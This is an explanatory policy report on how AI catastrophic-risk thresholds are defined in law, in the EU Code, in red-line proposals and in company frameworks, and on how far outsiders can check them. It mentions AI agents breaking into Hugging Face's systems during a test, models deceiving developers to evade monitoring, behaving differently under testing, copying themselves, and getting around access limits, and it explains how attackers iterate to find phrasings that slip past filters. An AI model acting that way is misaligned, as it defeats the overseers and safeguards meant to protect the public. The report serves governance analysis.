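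The hardest problem is checking the risk models. Insurers can compare their flood models with records of actual floods, but there has been no AI catastrophe to test these models against, and they are built to prevent one. Jackson and colleagues suggest testing individual links instead. An uplift trial, for example, could show whether novices using an AI model succeed as often as the experts predicted. They also recommend building several risk models with different assumptions. If these disagree about the total damage but agree on which safeguard helps most, a developer can act on the ranking, though a regulator can't use it to decide where to set the threshold.

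For now, deriving a threshold from an outcome is more useful for exposing assumptions than for producing the right number. A company that published its derivation would have to state how many attackers it expected and how well it thought its safeguards worked, and outsiders with better information could correct it. The company would also have a reason to revisit the threshold when one of those estimates changed. A derivation has to include outside factors such as the threat landscape, which capability thresholds often neglect, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026).

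Better research could improve every number in the calculation except the tolerated probability, which is a judgement about how much danger people should have to accept in return for the benefits of AI. Companies already make that judgement whenever they release a model, usually without stating it. Koessler and colleagues argue that regulators have more legitimacy to make it, because the public would bear most of the harm.

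## What laws and international proposals forbid

Regulators may have more right than companies to decide how much danger the public should accept. The US states of California, New York and Illinois have each defined a catastrophe by its casualties and costs, but none has so far set a maximum probability for one. A company does not break these states' laws just by contributing to a catastrophe.

### One definition in three states

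*California Senate Bill 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, defines "catastrophic risk" in two parts. The first sets a threshold for the harm from a single incident, either "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people" or more than a billion dollars in "damage to, or loss of, property". A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as damage.

The second part concerns what the AI did. The incident must involve a model doing at least one of three things:

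- giving someone "expert-level assistance" with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- acting "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- "evading the control of its frontier developer or user"

The definition is therefore narrower than a forbidden outcome. If a criminal gang gets a model to write its malware but directs a billion-dollar attack itself, the attack probably falls outside the definition because people supervised it. For weapons, giving a person expert-level help is enough to meet the definition.

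California's definition also sets a baseline by leaving out information that people can already find in much the same form "from a source other than a foundation model" (a general-purpose AI model trained on broad data). A company can therefore defend its model by pointing to a textbook, but it can't use the excuse that worried Koessler and colleagues, that a rival's chatbot already provides the same information.

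The New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* contain almost the same wording. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three definitions as "virtually identical". Both newer laws take effect on January 1, 2027, although developers have until 2028 to publish the safety frameworks that Illinois requires.

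The laws in all three states apply to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and they impose the heaviest duties only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

### What companies have to do about it

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework. It must describe how the company sets thresholds for deciding whether a model has "capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk", and what safeguards it applies as a result. The law therefore defines the outcome and leaves the company to work out which capabilities could cause it, much as Koessler and colleagues recommend. But they recommend choosing a tolerated probability first, whereas SB 53's only test is whether a risk is "foreseeable and material".

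California could have addressed capabilities more directly. An earlier version of its bill defined "dangerous capabilities" separately, but lawmakers merged that definition into "catastrophic risk" during revision, according to an analysis by the California Legislature.

The definition also determines some of what companies must disclose. They must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a model, and send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. A catastrophe is one of four kinds of "critical safety incident" that developers must report to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If people are in imminent danger, the developer must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

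The other three kinds of incident have a lower threshold. Two require a death or an injury, even to one person, after someone gains unauthorised access to a model's files or the developer loses control of the model. The last requires no injury and covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". This is close to a behavioural limit, but the deception triggers a report instead of a penalty. If thieves copied a company's most capable model, the company would not have to report the theft under this definition until someone was hurt.

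Under SB 53, California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation for failing to publish or file a required document, making a misleading statement about risk, failing to report an incident, or breaking its own framework. Causing a catastrophe is not itself a violation, so a company that followed its framework, told the truth and reported on time could contribute to hundreds of deaths without breaking the law's rules. Victims could still sue under other laws, since SB 53 leaves existing rights and remedies in place.

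The maximum fine for one violation is also a thousandth of the smallest property loss that counts as catastrophic, so it gives a company little extra reason to avoid a catastrophe. The fines are better suited to making companies follow their own frameworks. Before SB 53, a developer could abandon a voluntary framework and risk only its reputation.

Illinois enforces the same duties and adds an annual independent audit from 2028, the first such requirement in any state, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied with the law. A clean report would show that the company had followed the required process, but would not show that its models were safe.

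### The ban that New York removed

The first version of New York's RAISE Act contained a provision much closer to a legal red line. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), a large developer "shall not deploy a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk" of critical harm. The bill defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damages, from a weapon of mass destruction or from serious crimes that an AI committed without meaningful human intervention.

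Governor Kathy Hochul signed this version in December 2025, but only after lawmakers agreed to rewrite it. She signed the replacement on March 27, 2026, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The replacement omits the ban but covers smaller disasters, because the casualty figure fell from 100 to just over 50.

| | California SB 53 | New York, first version | New York, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
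|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths or serious injuries | More than 50 | 100 or more | More than 50 | More than 50 |
| Damage | More than $1 billion | At least $1 billion | More than $1 billion | More than $1 billion |
| Ban on releasing a dangerous model | No | Yes, if the risk was unreasonable | No | No |
| Usual time limit for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Highest fine for a first violation | $1 million | $10 million | $1 million | $1 million |
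| Highest fine for a later violation | $1 million | $30 million | $3 million | $3 million |

The original ban set a risk threshold but didn't give it a number. Courts often decide whether a risk was reasonable, but usually after an accident, when they can examine what went wrong. A New York judge might have had to rule on a model before its release, using the same disputed estimates that make risk thresholds hard for companies to apply. Developers could fairly have complained that they couldn't know in advance what level of risk was prohibited.

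Even so, the ban gave someone other than the developer the power to decide, because the attorney general could ask a court for an injunction that might have stopped a dangerous release before it hurt anyone. The amended act, as the New York State Senate published it, lets the attorney general seek only fines, for the same kinds of failure as in California. The first version also required developers to report the theft or escape of a model's files if it clearly raised the risk of critical harm, even if no one had been injured yet.

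### Risk tiers in the European Code

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks", but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds the Act vague about what that means in practice. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives more detail. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they meet the Act's requirements.

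The *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), the part of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice on severe risks, applies to models, not to the systems companies build from them. Signatories must always assess four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive cyber capabilities; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The Code doesn't specify how many deaths or how much damage would make any of these unacceptable.

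The EU's Code of Practice specifies the form a company's limits should take. Before testing a model, a signatory must define a series of risk tiers for each danger. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* explains that these tiers must be measurable and "defined in terms of model capabilities". Companies may add other measures, such as estimates of risk or of a model's propensities, meaning what it tends to do. For the four main dangers, these measures can supplement the capability-based definitions but cannot replace them.

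Signatories use the tiers to decide whether to proceed with a model. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), which compares company policies with the Code, they base their "go/no-go decisions" on whether the risks are acceptable. If the risks are too high, the company adds safeguards and reassesses the model, and it can't proceed until it finds the risks acceptable. The Code therefore includes a prohibition that California's law lacks, although each company decides which risks are acceptable.

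California sets how much harm counts as a catastrophe and lets companies choose their own capability thresholds, while the EU requires capability thresholds but leaves companies to decide how much harm they are trying to prevent. The two also treat rival models differently. Under the EU's Code, a company can skip the security measures for a model that is less capable than one anyone can already download. This makes sense for security, since a thief would gain little from stealing the weaker model, but one company's open release can then lower the standard for others.

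### The case for banning acts

Laws about outcomes and laws about capabilities both require someone to predict what will happen in the world. In the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, published in March 2025, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and eight colleagues instead propose forbidding particular acts by AI systems, which they treat separately from limits on use. Under their proposal, for example, an AI agent must not spy on someone through a webcam, even if doing so would help with a legitimate request.

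They want red lines to meet three tests. The forbidden act should be well defined and measurable, it should be severe enough that almost everyone finds it unacceptable, and the rule should apply in every country and context. They examine nine possibilities, without recommending that governments adopt them all. An AI system might be forbidden to:

- copy itself autonomously
- break into computer systems
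- advise on weapons of mass destruction
- physically attack people
- pass itself off as human
- defame real people
- carry out unauthorised surveillance
- disclose private information
- discriminate

People can recognise a breach of this kind of limit without estimating its consequences. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems while taking a hacking test. Nobody has reported injuries or losses anywhere near a billion dollars, so the incident falls far short of a catastrophe under SB 53. A capability threshold would have determined which precautions the agents needed. Under a ban on breaking into computers, entering the systems without permission would itself have been a violation.

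Behavioural limits are also easier to reconcile with useful models. They allow a system to contain any amount of information about software flaws and to repair them, provided it never attacks a computer without the owner's consent. Developers and regulators don't have to decide whether that information is too dangerous for a system to contain.

The most ambitious part of the proposal by Russell and colleagues puts the burden of proof on developers, who would have to give "high-confidence guarantees" that their systems will comply, as engineers do for aircraft and nuclear plants. They argue that a good red line should be difficult to satisfy, so that a company can't meet it just by filtering the system's answers. Developers now often build a system first and then try to reduce its harmful tendencies. If they had to show beforehand that it would not break into computers, they would have to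 understand it much better, and a company that could not make a convincing case would have to wait.

Testing alone would not get them there. Suppose testers give a system realistic tasks, each independent of the others, and never see a breach. To be 95% confident that the true rate of breaches is below a chosen limit, they need roughly

number of clean tests = 3 ÷ highest tolerated rate of breaches

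To show that a system breaks a rule no more than once in a million tasks, testers need about three million tests without a breach. A system that performed a billion tasks a day could meet this limit and still break the rule a thousand times daily. A limit of one breach in a billion tasks would require three billion such tests, and people who want the system to misbehave won't restrict themselves to realistic tasks.

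Russell and colleagues consider formal proof the gold standard because it can cover cases that nobody has tested. They would also accept a safety case, and they want built-in safeguards in case the argument is wrong, including monitors that can shut a system down automatically. But a proof requires an exact definition of the forbidden act. "Copying itself" might be possible to define exactly, but "discriminating" means different things in different countries.

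They admit that the line on weapons is also hard to define. Whether advice on weapons of mass destruction counts as effective "depends on the intent and background knowledge of the user". A system could give three users the same explanation of how a nerve agent affects the body, and it might help a medical student pass an exam, mean nothing to a novice, and give a skilled chemist the one fact they were missing.

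This is a large gap, because Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all treat such weapons as a major danger. Behavioural limits work best when the act itself is wrong, as with a break-in. When the wrong depends on what another person does with an answer, a rule has to account for how much the answer helped, which uplift and capability thresholds are designed to measure.

### Abilities and acts in the Beijing statement

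A year earlier, Western and Chinese scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) had set out five red lines in their *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), often called the Beijing statement. The five mix several kinds of limit, and only the one on seeking power is a straightforward ban on behaviour.

Three of the other red lines forbid abilities. No AI system should "be able to" copy or improve itself without human approval and help, carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks autonomously, or consistently mislead its designers and regulators about whether it might cross the other lines. The remaining red line is about weapons, and part of it describes uplift: no system should "substantially increase the ability of actors to design weapons of mass destruction". With this wording, the scientists did not have to define harmful advice, but they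 also did not define "substantially".

The difference between what a model does and what it can do has become important since 2024. Some models can now complete a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, and Astra has found and exploited previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser. A model that could do the same to a real company would cross the Beijing line on cyberattacks even if it never attacked anyone. A government that adopted that line would probably have to ban the strongest models or abandon the rule. Under Russell and colleagues' version, the developer could keep selling the model if it had good evidence that the model wouldn't break in anywhere.

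A ban on a dangerous ability protects against misuse of a stolen model. Criminals can retrain a well-behaved model to attack, but they can't easily give it an ability it never had.

Like Russell and colleagues, the scientists put the burden of proof on developers, who could meet it with "rigorous empirical evaluations, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs". To enforce the lines, they proposed that governments register models and training runs above certain compute or capability thresholds, and allow access to their markets only if an international audit found that the developer's home country met global standards.

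### The Global Call and the Athens Roundtable

In September 2025, The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, helped launch the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* at the United Nations General Assembly. The *Global Call* urges governments to reach an international agreement on red lines that are "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms" by the end of 2026. As of early December 2026, governments look very unlikely to meet that deadline.

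The call lists dangers, from engineered pandemics to mass unemployment, but doesn't specify what any red line should forbid. Governments would have to decide whether to forbid outcomes, capabilities or behaviour before they could discuss where to set the limits.

Within three months of the launch, 76 experts from 16 countries tried to make some of those choices. They met in London on December 4, 2025, at the Athens Roundtable, an annual conference on AI and the rule of law. Participants included people from governments, AI companies, universities and civil society. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* groups their proposals into seven areas: manipulation and children's safety, loss of control, cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, critical infrastructure, military AI, and human rights. The proposals had notable support among participants but not full consensus.

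The experts proposed almost every kind of limit except one that forbids an outcome alone. On **behaviour**, they said AI systems must never encourage suicide or produce information that could help someone build a weapon of mass destruction. Their limits on **capability** would keep a system off the market if it had "superhuman persuasion" abilities or could generate child sexual abuse material. Their limits on **use** include bans on letting AI decide criminal sentences, monitor people for their political beliefs, or attack human targets without meaningful human control.

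The participants also proposed limits on **access**, which do not fit neatly into any of those groups. Advanced models would have no direct control over power grids, large financial services or the computers that run them. An inspector could check such a rule by looking at a system's permissions, without first assessing the model's capabilities or goals. But the participants recognised that a capable model might get around the rule by finding a security flaw or persuading a person to act on its behalf.

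The table below shows how differently the drafters express three of the same worries.

| Worry | State laws | Beijing statement | Russell and colleagues | Athens Roundtable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons of mass destruction | Expert-level help that contributes to a catastrophe | No substantial increase in people's ability to design them | No help for malicious actors developing them | No answers that could help malicious actors develop them |
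| Cyberattacks | An unsupervised attack that contributes to a catastrophe | No ability to carry out seriously damaging attacks autonomously | No unauthorised break-ins | No release of models that can communicate in hidden codes, and strict limits on access to sensitive data |
| Loss of control | Evading control in a way that contributes to a catastrophe | No ability to copy or improve itself without human approval and help | No autonomous copying | No updating its own weights in real time, and no control of its own hardware |

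The Athens participants had trouble deciding where to set some of these limits. AI systems already help develop their successors, so any line between acceptable and unacceptable self-improvement would look arbitrary. The participants also expected governments to claim national security exemptions, and thought any universal rule on loss of control would require cooperation between the United States and China.

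They broadly agreed that governments should not wait for an ambitious treaty. For weapons, several wanted to apply the existing biological, chemical and nuclear treaties to AI through court rulings, since a new agreement might be weaker. In other areas, they preferred to write red lines into government purchasing rules, financing arrangements and model laws that countries could adapt. They also suggested that regulators start by holding AI companies to their own frameworks, as California has been able to do since January 2026.

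Under one of their proposals, governments would set the safety outcomes and the acceptable level of risk, a number missing from the state laws. They would license independent organisations to work out the technical criteria and test models against them. A company that failed the tests could lose its licence to operate.

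## Which commitments outsiders can check

Under the licensing scheme proposed at the Athens Roundtable, independent organisations would decide whether a model had passed its tests. They could do that only for limits that outsiders can check. A checkable limit is clear enough that two people would apply it the same way. Someone can test for compliance before anyone is hurt, an outsider can repeat the test, and an investigator can prove a violation afterwards.

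A speed limit does well on all of these criteria, while limits on AI do much worse. The speed limit is posted on a sign, a radar gun can detect speeding before a crash, a second officer can take another reading, and courts accept a photograph as evidence.

| Question | Forbidden outcome | Capability threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Is the limit clear? | Mostly. People can count deaths and dollars, but they may disagree about the model's part in causing them | Partly. A test score is clear, but "significantly help" is not |
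| Can anyone test it before harm? | Rarely. Testers can stage a theft but not an epidemic | Yes, though the tests cover only some of what an attacker needs |
| Can an outsider repeat the test? | Rarely. The owner of the systems has to let the testers in | Partly. Anyone can rerun a public set of questions, but few can repeat a laboratory trial |
| Can anyone prove a breach afterwards? | Partly. The event is public, but the evidence about the model may not be | Partly. Testers can re-examine a saved model if the company cooperates |

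Forbidden outcomes are easier to define, while capability thresholds are easier to test in time to prevent harm.

### Clear wording

The first half of California's definition of catastrophic risk is fairly easy to apply, because a coroner can establish whether an incident killed more than 50 people and an insurer can estimate whether it destroyed a billion dollars of property. The second half, which covers what the AI contributed, is harder to apply.

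Capability thresholds depend much more on judgement. A model crosses Anthropic's threshold for new chemical and biological weapons if it can "functionally substitute" for the rare experts whose scarcity is now the main barrier to developing such weapons. In its September 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic explains that a well-resourced team using a model that crosses the threshold could do work that would otherwise require recruiting one of a few world-leading specialists.

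Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that until May 2026 the question was whether a model could "significantly help". The change in wording matters because a model might help a great deal without replacing a specialist. In June, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed the threshold, though it called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". An outsider applying the old wording could reasonably have concluded that the model had crossed the threshold.

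More exact wording would settle such arguments, but it can make a commitment track the danger less closely. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers about AI that automates AI research. Participants described a "specification problem", in which a more precise threshold, such as a particular benchmark score, is a worse match for the danger it is supposed to represent. Forbidden outcomes mostly avoid this problem, because the deaths being counted are themselves the harm to be prevented.

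### The zone of ambiguity

In February 2026, after using capability thresholds for more than two years, Anthropic wrote that these pre-set levels had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Some models had clearly come close to a threshold, but the company could not establish whether they had crossed it.

Its main example of this "zone of ambiguity" is biology. Anthropic's models pass most of the tests it can run quickly and easily, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing those tests isn't strong evidence that the risk is high. Slower studies have not settled the matter, partly because more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

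Anthropic added the safeguards anyway, as a precaution. A company can do that without being certain, but persuading others is harder. Anthropic had hoped that when a model reached an important threshold, the evidence would convince rivals and governments to act too, but it found that its own uncertainty made its case weak.

High test scores don't always establish whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. In the September results, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, where Anthropic considers anything above 0.80 notable. On a set of virology questions that include images, it scored 0.58, while human experts averaged 0.22. Yet Anthropic found it "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model crosses even its lower threshold, which covers known weapons, though it treats Mythos 5.1 as having done so.

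### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Researchers can test whether high scores lead to practical skill by observing what people manage to do in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, all with little or no experience of laboratory biology. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

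The researchers assigned 76 people at random to use the internet without AI, and 77 to use the internet and AI models. The AI group could choose among the leading models of the time:

- **Anthropic:** the Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 series, with Opus 4.1 added near the end
- **Google:** the Gemini 2.5 series
- **OpenAI:** o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.5 and the GPT-4 series, with GPT-5 added from August 7

The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

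Everyone worked alone on five tasks based on the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. They practised measuring tiny volumes of liquid, grew human cells, assembled pieces of DNA, produced a harmless virus and measured RNA. They received safety training and a four-hour introduction to using AI, but no instructions for the experiments. They had to choose which materials to request from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

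The main measure was whether a participant completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group completed all three (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The difference was too small to be meaningful, and two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead.

The models seemed to help more with individual steps. In the AI group, 68.8% of participants succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the internet group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The AI group also reached that goal about six days earlier. At 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group had got that far. Assembling DNA was harder, because the models often gave participants incorrect sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

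Hong and colleagues later combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62. A regulator that capped uplift at a factor of 1.5, as in the earlier worked example, could not have told from this trial whether the models exceeded the cap.

The trial was too small because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. A trial would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%.

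The trial is a capability check that outsiders can examine, because the researchers registered their main measure in advance and published the counts and the list of models. The results are reassuring about what novices could do with the AI of mid-2025. They are much weaker evidence about a 2026 model or people with more training, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating them as a worst case. The trial also didn't test whether anyone could complete a real project from start to finish, because it left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory.

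The paper appeared in February 2026, six months after the trial ended. A company that releases a new model every few months can't wait that long for each result. If it relies on an older trial instead, it has to argue that the new model isn't different enough to change the result, and outsiders again have to judge an argument.

### The judgement on Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic based its November 2026 decision about Claude Mythos 5.2 on faster tests with experts. It gave teams 16 hours to write research plans with the model's help. One scenario involved phages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, and another involved rare-earth elements. Graders then scored the plans and estimated how long the same work would have taken without the model.

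They put that at 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 thought they could not have completed the task in 16 hours without Mythos 5.2. But no plan scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model cited loosely relevant research and overestimated how original its ideas were. Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold for new weapons.

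The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes these results and agrees with the conclusion, but says Anthropic should clarify "what kind of higher number would have triggered the threshold". Outsiders can see that the estimate rose from 8.4 days to 15, but they can't tell whether 30 would have crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz also doubts that this method will catch a sudden jump in ability before it happens.

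Anthropic could make its next decision easier to check by stating in advance which result would cross the threshold. It might, for instance, choose a feasibility score of 7 out of 10 by a team without specialists. The number would be somewhat arbitrary, and the company might have to change it, but outsiders could see any change.

Another problem with expert ratings is that experts disagree. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 in September, two chemistry experts rated its help as comparable to that of a knowledgeable specialist. A third expert gave it 0 on a scale of 0 to 4, meaning it offered nothing useful beyond textbooks and a simple web search. With so few raters, the choice of experts could change the result.

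### Repeating a company's tests

The easiest tests to repeat are benchmarks, fixed sets of questions that a computer can mark. The research group Epoch AI found that these made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological risk tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. They were the only tests whose published results Epoch AI could interpret clearly, because companies gave too little detail about the others. But Anthropic's models now mostly pass quick tests of this kind. Trials with people are more informative, though outsiders can seldom repeat them.

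Outsiders may also be unable to get the version of the model they need to test. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, but organisations have to apply for access to Mythos. For much of its September testing, Anthropic used a version trained without the usual refusals, because refusals would have lowered the scores. A member of the public who asked Fable the same questions would learn more about its safeguards than about its abilities.

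A capability threshold usually commits a company to adding safeguards, and outsiders can check some of these, such as filters, by trying to get past them. It is much easier for outsiders to check whether the filters work than whether the company was right to think it needed them.

Outsiders cannot test a model that a company keeps to itself. Of the 20 researchers who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, half expected companies to restrict models that could speed up AI research to internal use, and only a fifth expected public release. Thresholds for automated research may therefore apply mainly to models that outsiders never see.

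Companies can let outsiders check more by giving reviewers access to unpublished material. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined Anthropic's February 2026 argument that its models posed very little catastrophic risk from automating research. Anthropic gave METR unpublished material for the review. METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, which is different from finding that the risk was high. The public would have had difficulty reaching even that limited verdict without METR's access.

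The version of Anthropic's policy released that month also provides for a different kind of review, in which outside experts examine a risk report with few or no redactions and comment publicly on its reasoning. The company requires this review only in certain circumstances, and it chooses the reviewers, who it says should have no major conflicts of interest. A regulator that wanted independent checks would probably prefer to choose the reviewers itself.

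Reviewers can disagree more usefully when a threshold includes a number. One way to meet Anthropic's threshold for automated research is for the pace of AI progress to double. In November 2026, according to Mowshowitz, METR estimated that AI was speeding up research and development inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, possibly as much as 3. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold, and Mowshowitz disagreed. METR's estimate doesn't settle whether it had, because faster research may not produce equally fast progress and the threshold has other conditions. But readers can see how close the company is, which they cannot do with wording such as "functionally substitute".

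Outsiders can repeat even fewer tests when a commitment forbids an outcome. A bank supervisor can have a second team of testers repeat an attempted theft, but nobody can start an epidemic to check a company's claim that its model could not cause one.

### What a clean record proves

A company may report that testers tried hundreds of times to misuse its model and never succeeded. The calculation used earlier for breaches of behavioural limits applies here too. If each attempt is independent and succeeds with probability p, the highest success rate that n clean attempts leave plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one that gives a 5% chance of n failures:

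(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If all n attempts fail, the 95% upper limit on the true success rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 attempts with no success, the true rate could still be about 1%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 attempts with no success. If one of the 300 attempts succeeds, the limit rises to about 1.6%.

The same calculation is discouraging for forbidden outcomes, since people can't run 300 trials of a catastrophe and can only count the years without one. Ten years without an AI-assisted catastrophe would still be consistent with a 26% chance each year. To show that the chance was below 1 in 10,000 a year, people would need about 30,000 uneventful years, with AI and its users staying the same throughout.

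Even the figures for tests hold only if the attempts resemble what the model will face after release. That assumption is fairly reasonable for accidents. If an AI agent handles 3,000 ordinary customer requests without deleting anyone's files, and later requests are similar, the company can be fairly confident that deletions will be rare.

People who attack a model on purpose look for weaknesses, learn from each refusal and change their approach, so random testing can miss what they find. Suppose one phrasing in 10,000 gets past a model's filters. Testers who try 300 phrasings at random have a 3% chance of finding one. An attacker who studies how the filters respond may find one much sooner and post it online. Everyone who copies it can then get past the filters almost every time until the developer fixes the problem.

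Attackers also keep trying. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, someone who makes 300 attempts has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. So a clean record of 300 tests gives little assurance against one person who spends a weekend trying, let alone thousands of people.

The tests may also not be independent. If ten testers each have one idea and try 30 variations of it, the company has 300 results but perhaps only ten independent tests. With ten, the success rate could plausibly be as high as 26%. The record is even less reliable if models behave differently when they detect a test.

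Testers can get closer to real conditions by choosing their own methods, sharing what they learn and continuing for weeks, as attackers would. If they still fail to break in, that is better evidence, but there is no longer a simple formula for turning it into a probability.

### Proving a breach afterwards

Outsiders would notice a catastrophe but might struggle to tell what part a model played in it. Suppose someone releases a chemical weapon, and police discover that the attacker had consulted a chatbot. To prove that the model made the attack possible, investigators would have to show that the attacker would have failed without it, and they can't rerun the attack to find out.

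A trial offers some indication of how difficult this would be. In the study by Hong and colleagues, 68.8% of people with AI succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of people without it. Taking those rates at face value, and assuming that AI never caused anyone to fail, the share of the AI group's successes that depended on the models would be

(68.8 − 55.3) ÷ 68.8 ≈ 20%

Any one of those successful participants would probably have succeeded without the model. An investigator relying only on these averages could not conclude that the model's help was probably decisive unless the model had at least doubled the success rate.

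Records of the conversations could provide stronger evidence, for instance if they showed the model correcting a mistake that would have ruined the weapon. But those records normally belong to the company, and there may be none if the attacker downloaded a model and ran it privately.

Intent can be unclear even to a company that has the records, because legitimate research and weapons work can look alike. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports that Anthropic blocked scientists who had used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development". The word "could" leaves open whether the scientists intended to develop weapons.

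If a company keeps a copy of a model, testers can check years later, with better methods, whether it crossed a capability threshold. They might find that it did when the company thought it hadn't. That wouldn't necessarily prove that the company broke its commitment, since it may have reached an honest conclusion from the tests available at the time.

A missing safeguard is easier to prove, because a filter is either on or off. According to Constantin, Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report that for 11 months its bioweapon filters had not been running on its contractors' conversations with its models, some 133 million exchanges in all. Outsiders learned of the gap from this disclosure and had little chance of discovering it themselves, because they could not have inferred from the filters for ordinary customers whether contractors' conversations were filtered.

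### How the companies' frameworks score

Companies could make checking easier by writing commitments that people can test against the record. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which the non-profit SaferAI published in December 2025, scored twelve companies on how far they had done so. Its 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, covered how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks and how they govern their own decisions.

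Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so much of the shortfall is not due to unsolved science. The gap between the median and the combined best practices was largest in governance, where the scores were 20% and 75%.

The twelve frameworks assessed included the previous version of Meta's. Its outcome-based approach did not put it ahead, since no company scored higher than Anthropic. All twelve companies, including Meta, scored below 25% on stating how much risk is acceptable. A company can name the catastrophe it wants to prevent without specifying what probability of that catastrophe it considers too high.

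The assessors found many commitments too vague for anyone to check whether a company had kept them. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps, including pausing development. A company that promises only to consider a pause can keep that promise without pausing. Readers often couldn't tell who would make the final decision, or who could veto it. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors.

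These scores measure what companies have written down, so a careful company with a short policy could score badly, and a careless one could score well by promising more than it does. The assessors also had to use their judgement, though they published a quotation and an explanation for each score so that others could challenge it.

### What AI researchers think of verification

Field and colleagues interviewed researchers in August and September 2025 and found them divided on whether red lines for automated research were a good idea. Even supporters expected difficulties. One researcher at a leading company thought it would be "a nightmare" to get people to verify that they were following the rules. Almost any software could count as AI improving itself if the definition were broad enough. Some participants also feared that enforcement would require authoritarian control or intrusive surveillance.

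A former company researcher described red lines as "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". A fixed rule will sometimes stop harmless work, but a company can't get around it as easily as it might persuade a human supervisor. This advantage depends on the rule being clear, and most current thresholds are not clear.

Almost all participants favoured more transparency, and five clearly preferred it to fixed limits. They suggested requiring companies to report how far they had automated their research and which models they were using internally. The interviews can't show how common these views are, because only 25 of the 182 researchers invited took part and the sample wasn't random.

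Under mandatory reporting, outsiders have to establish only whether a company told the truth about a model, not whether the model is dangerous. California already fines large developers for misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But to catch a false report, a regulator needs another source of information, such as an auditor with access to the company's records or an employee willing to come forward.

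## Which commitments are harder to game

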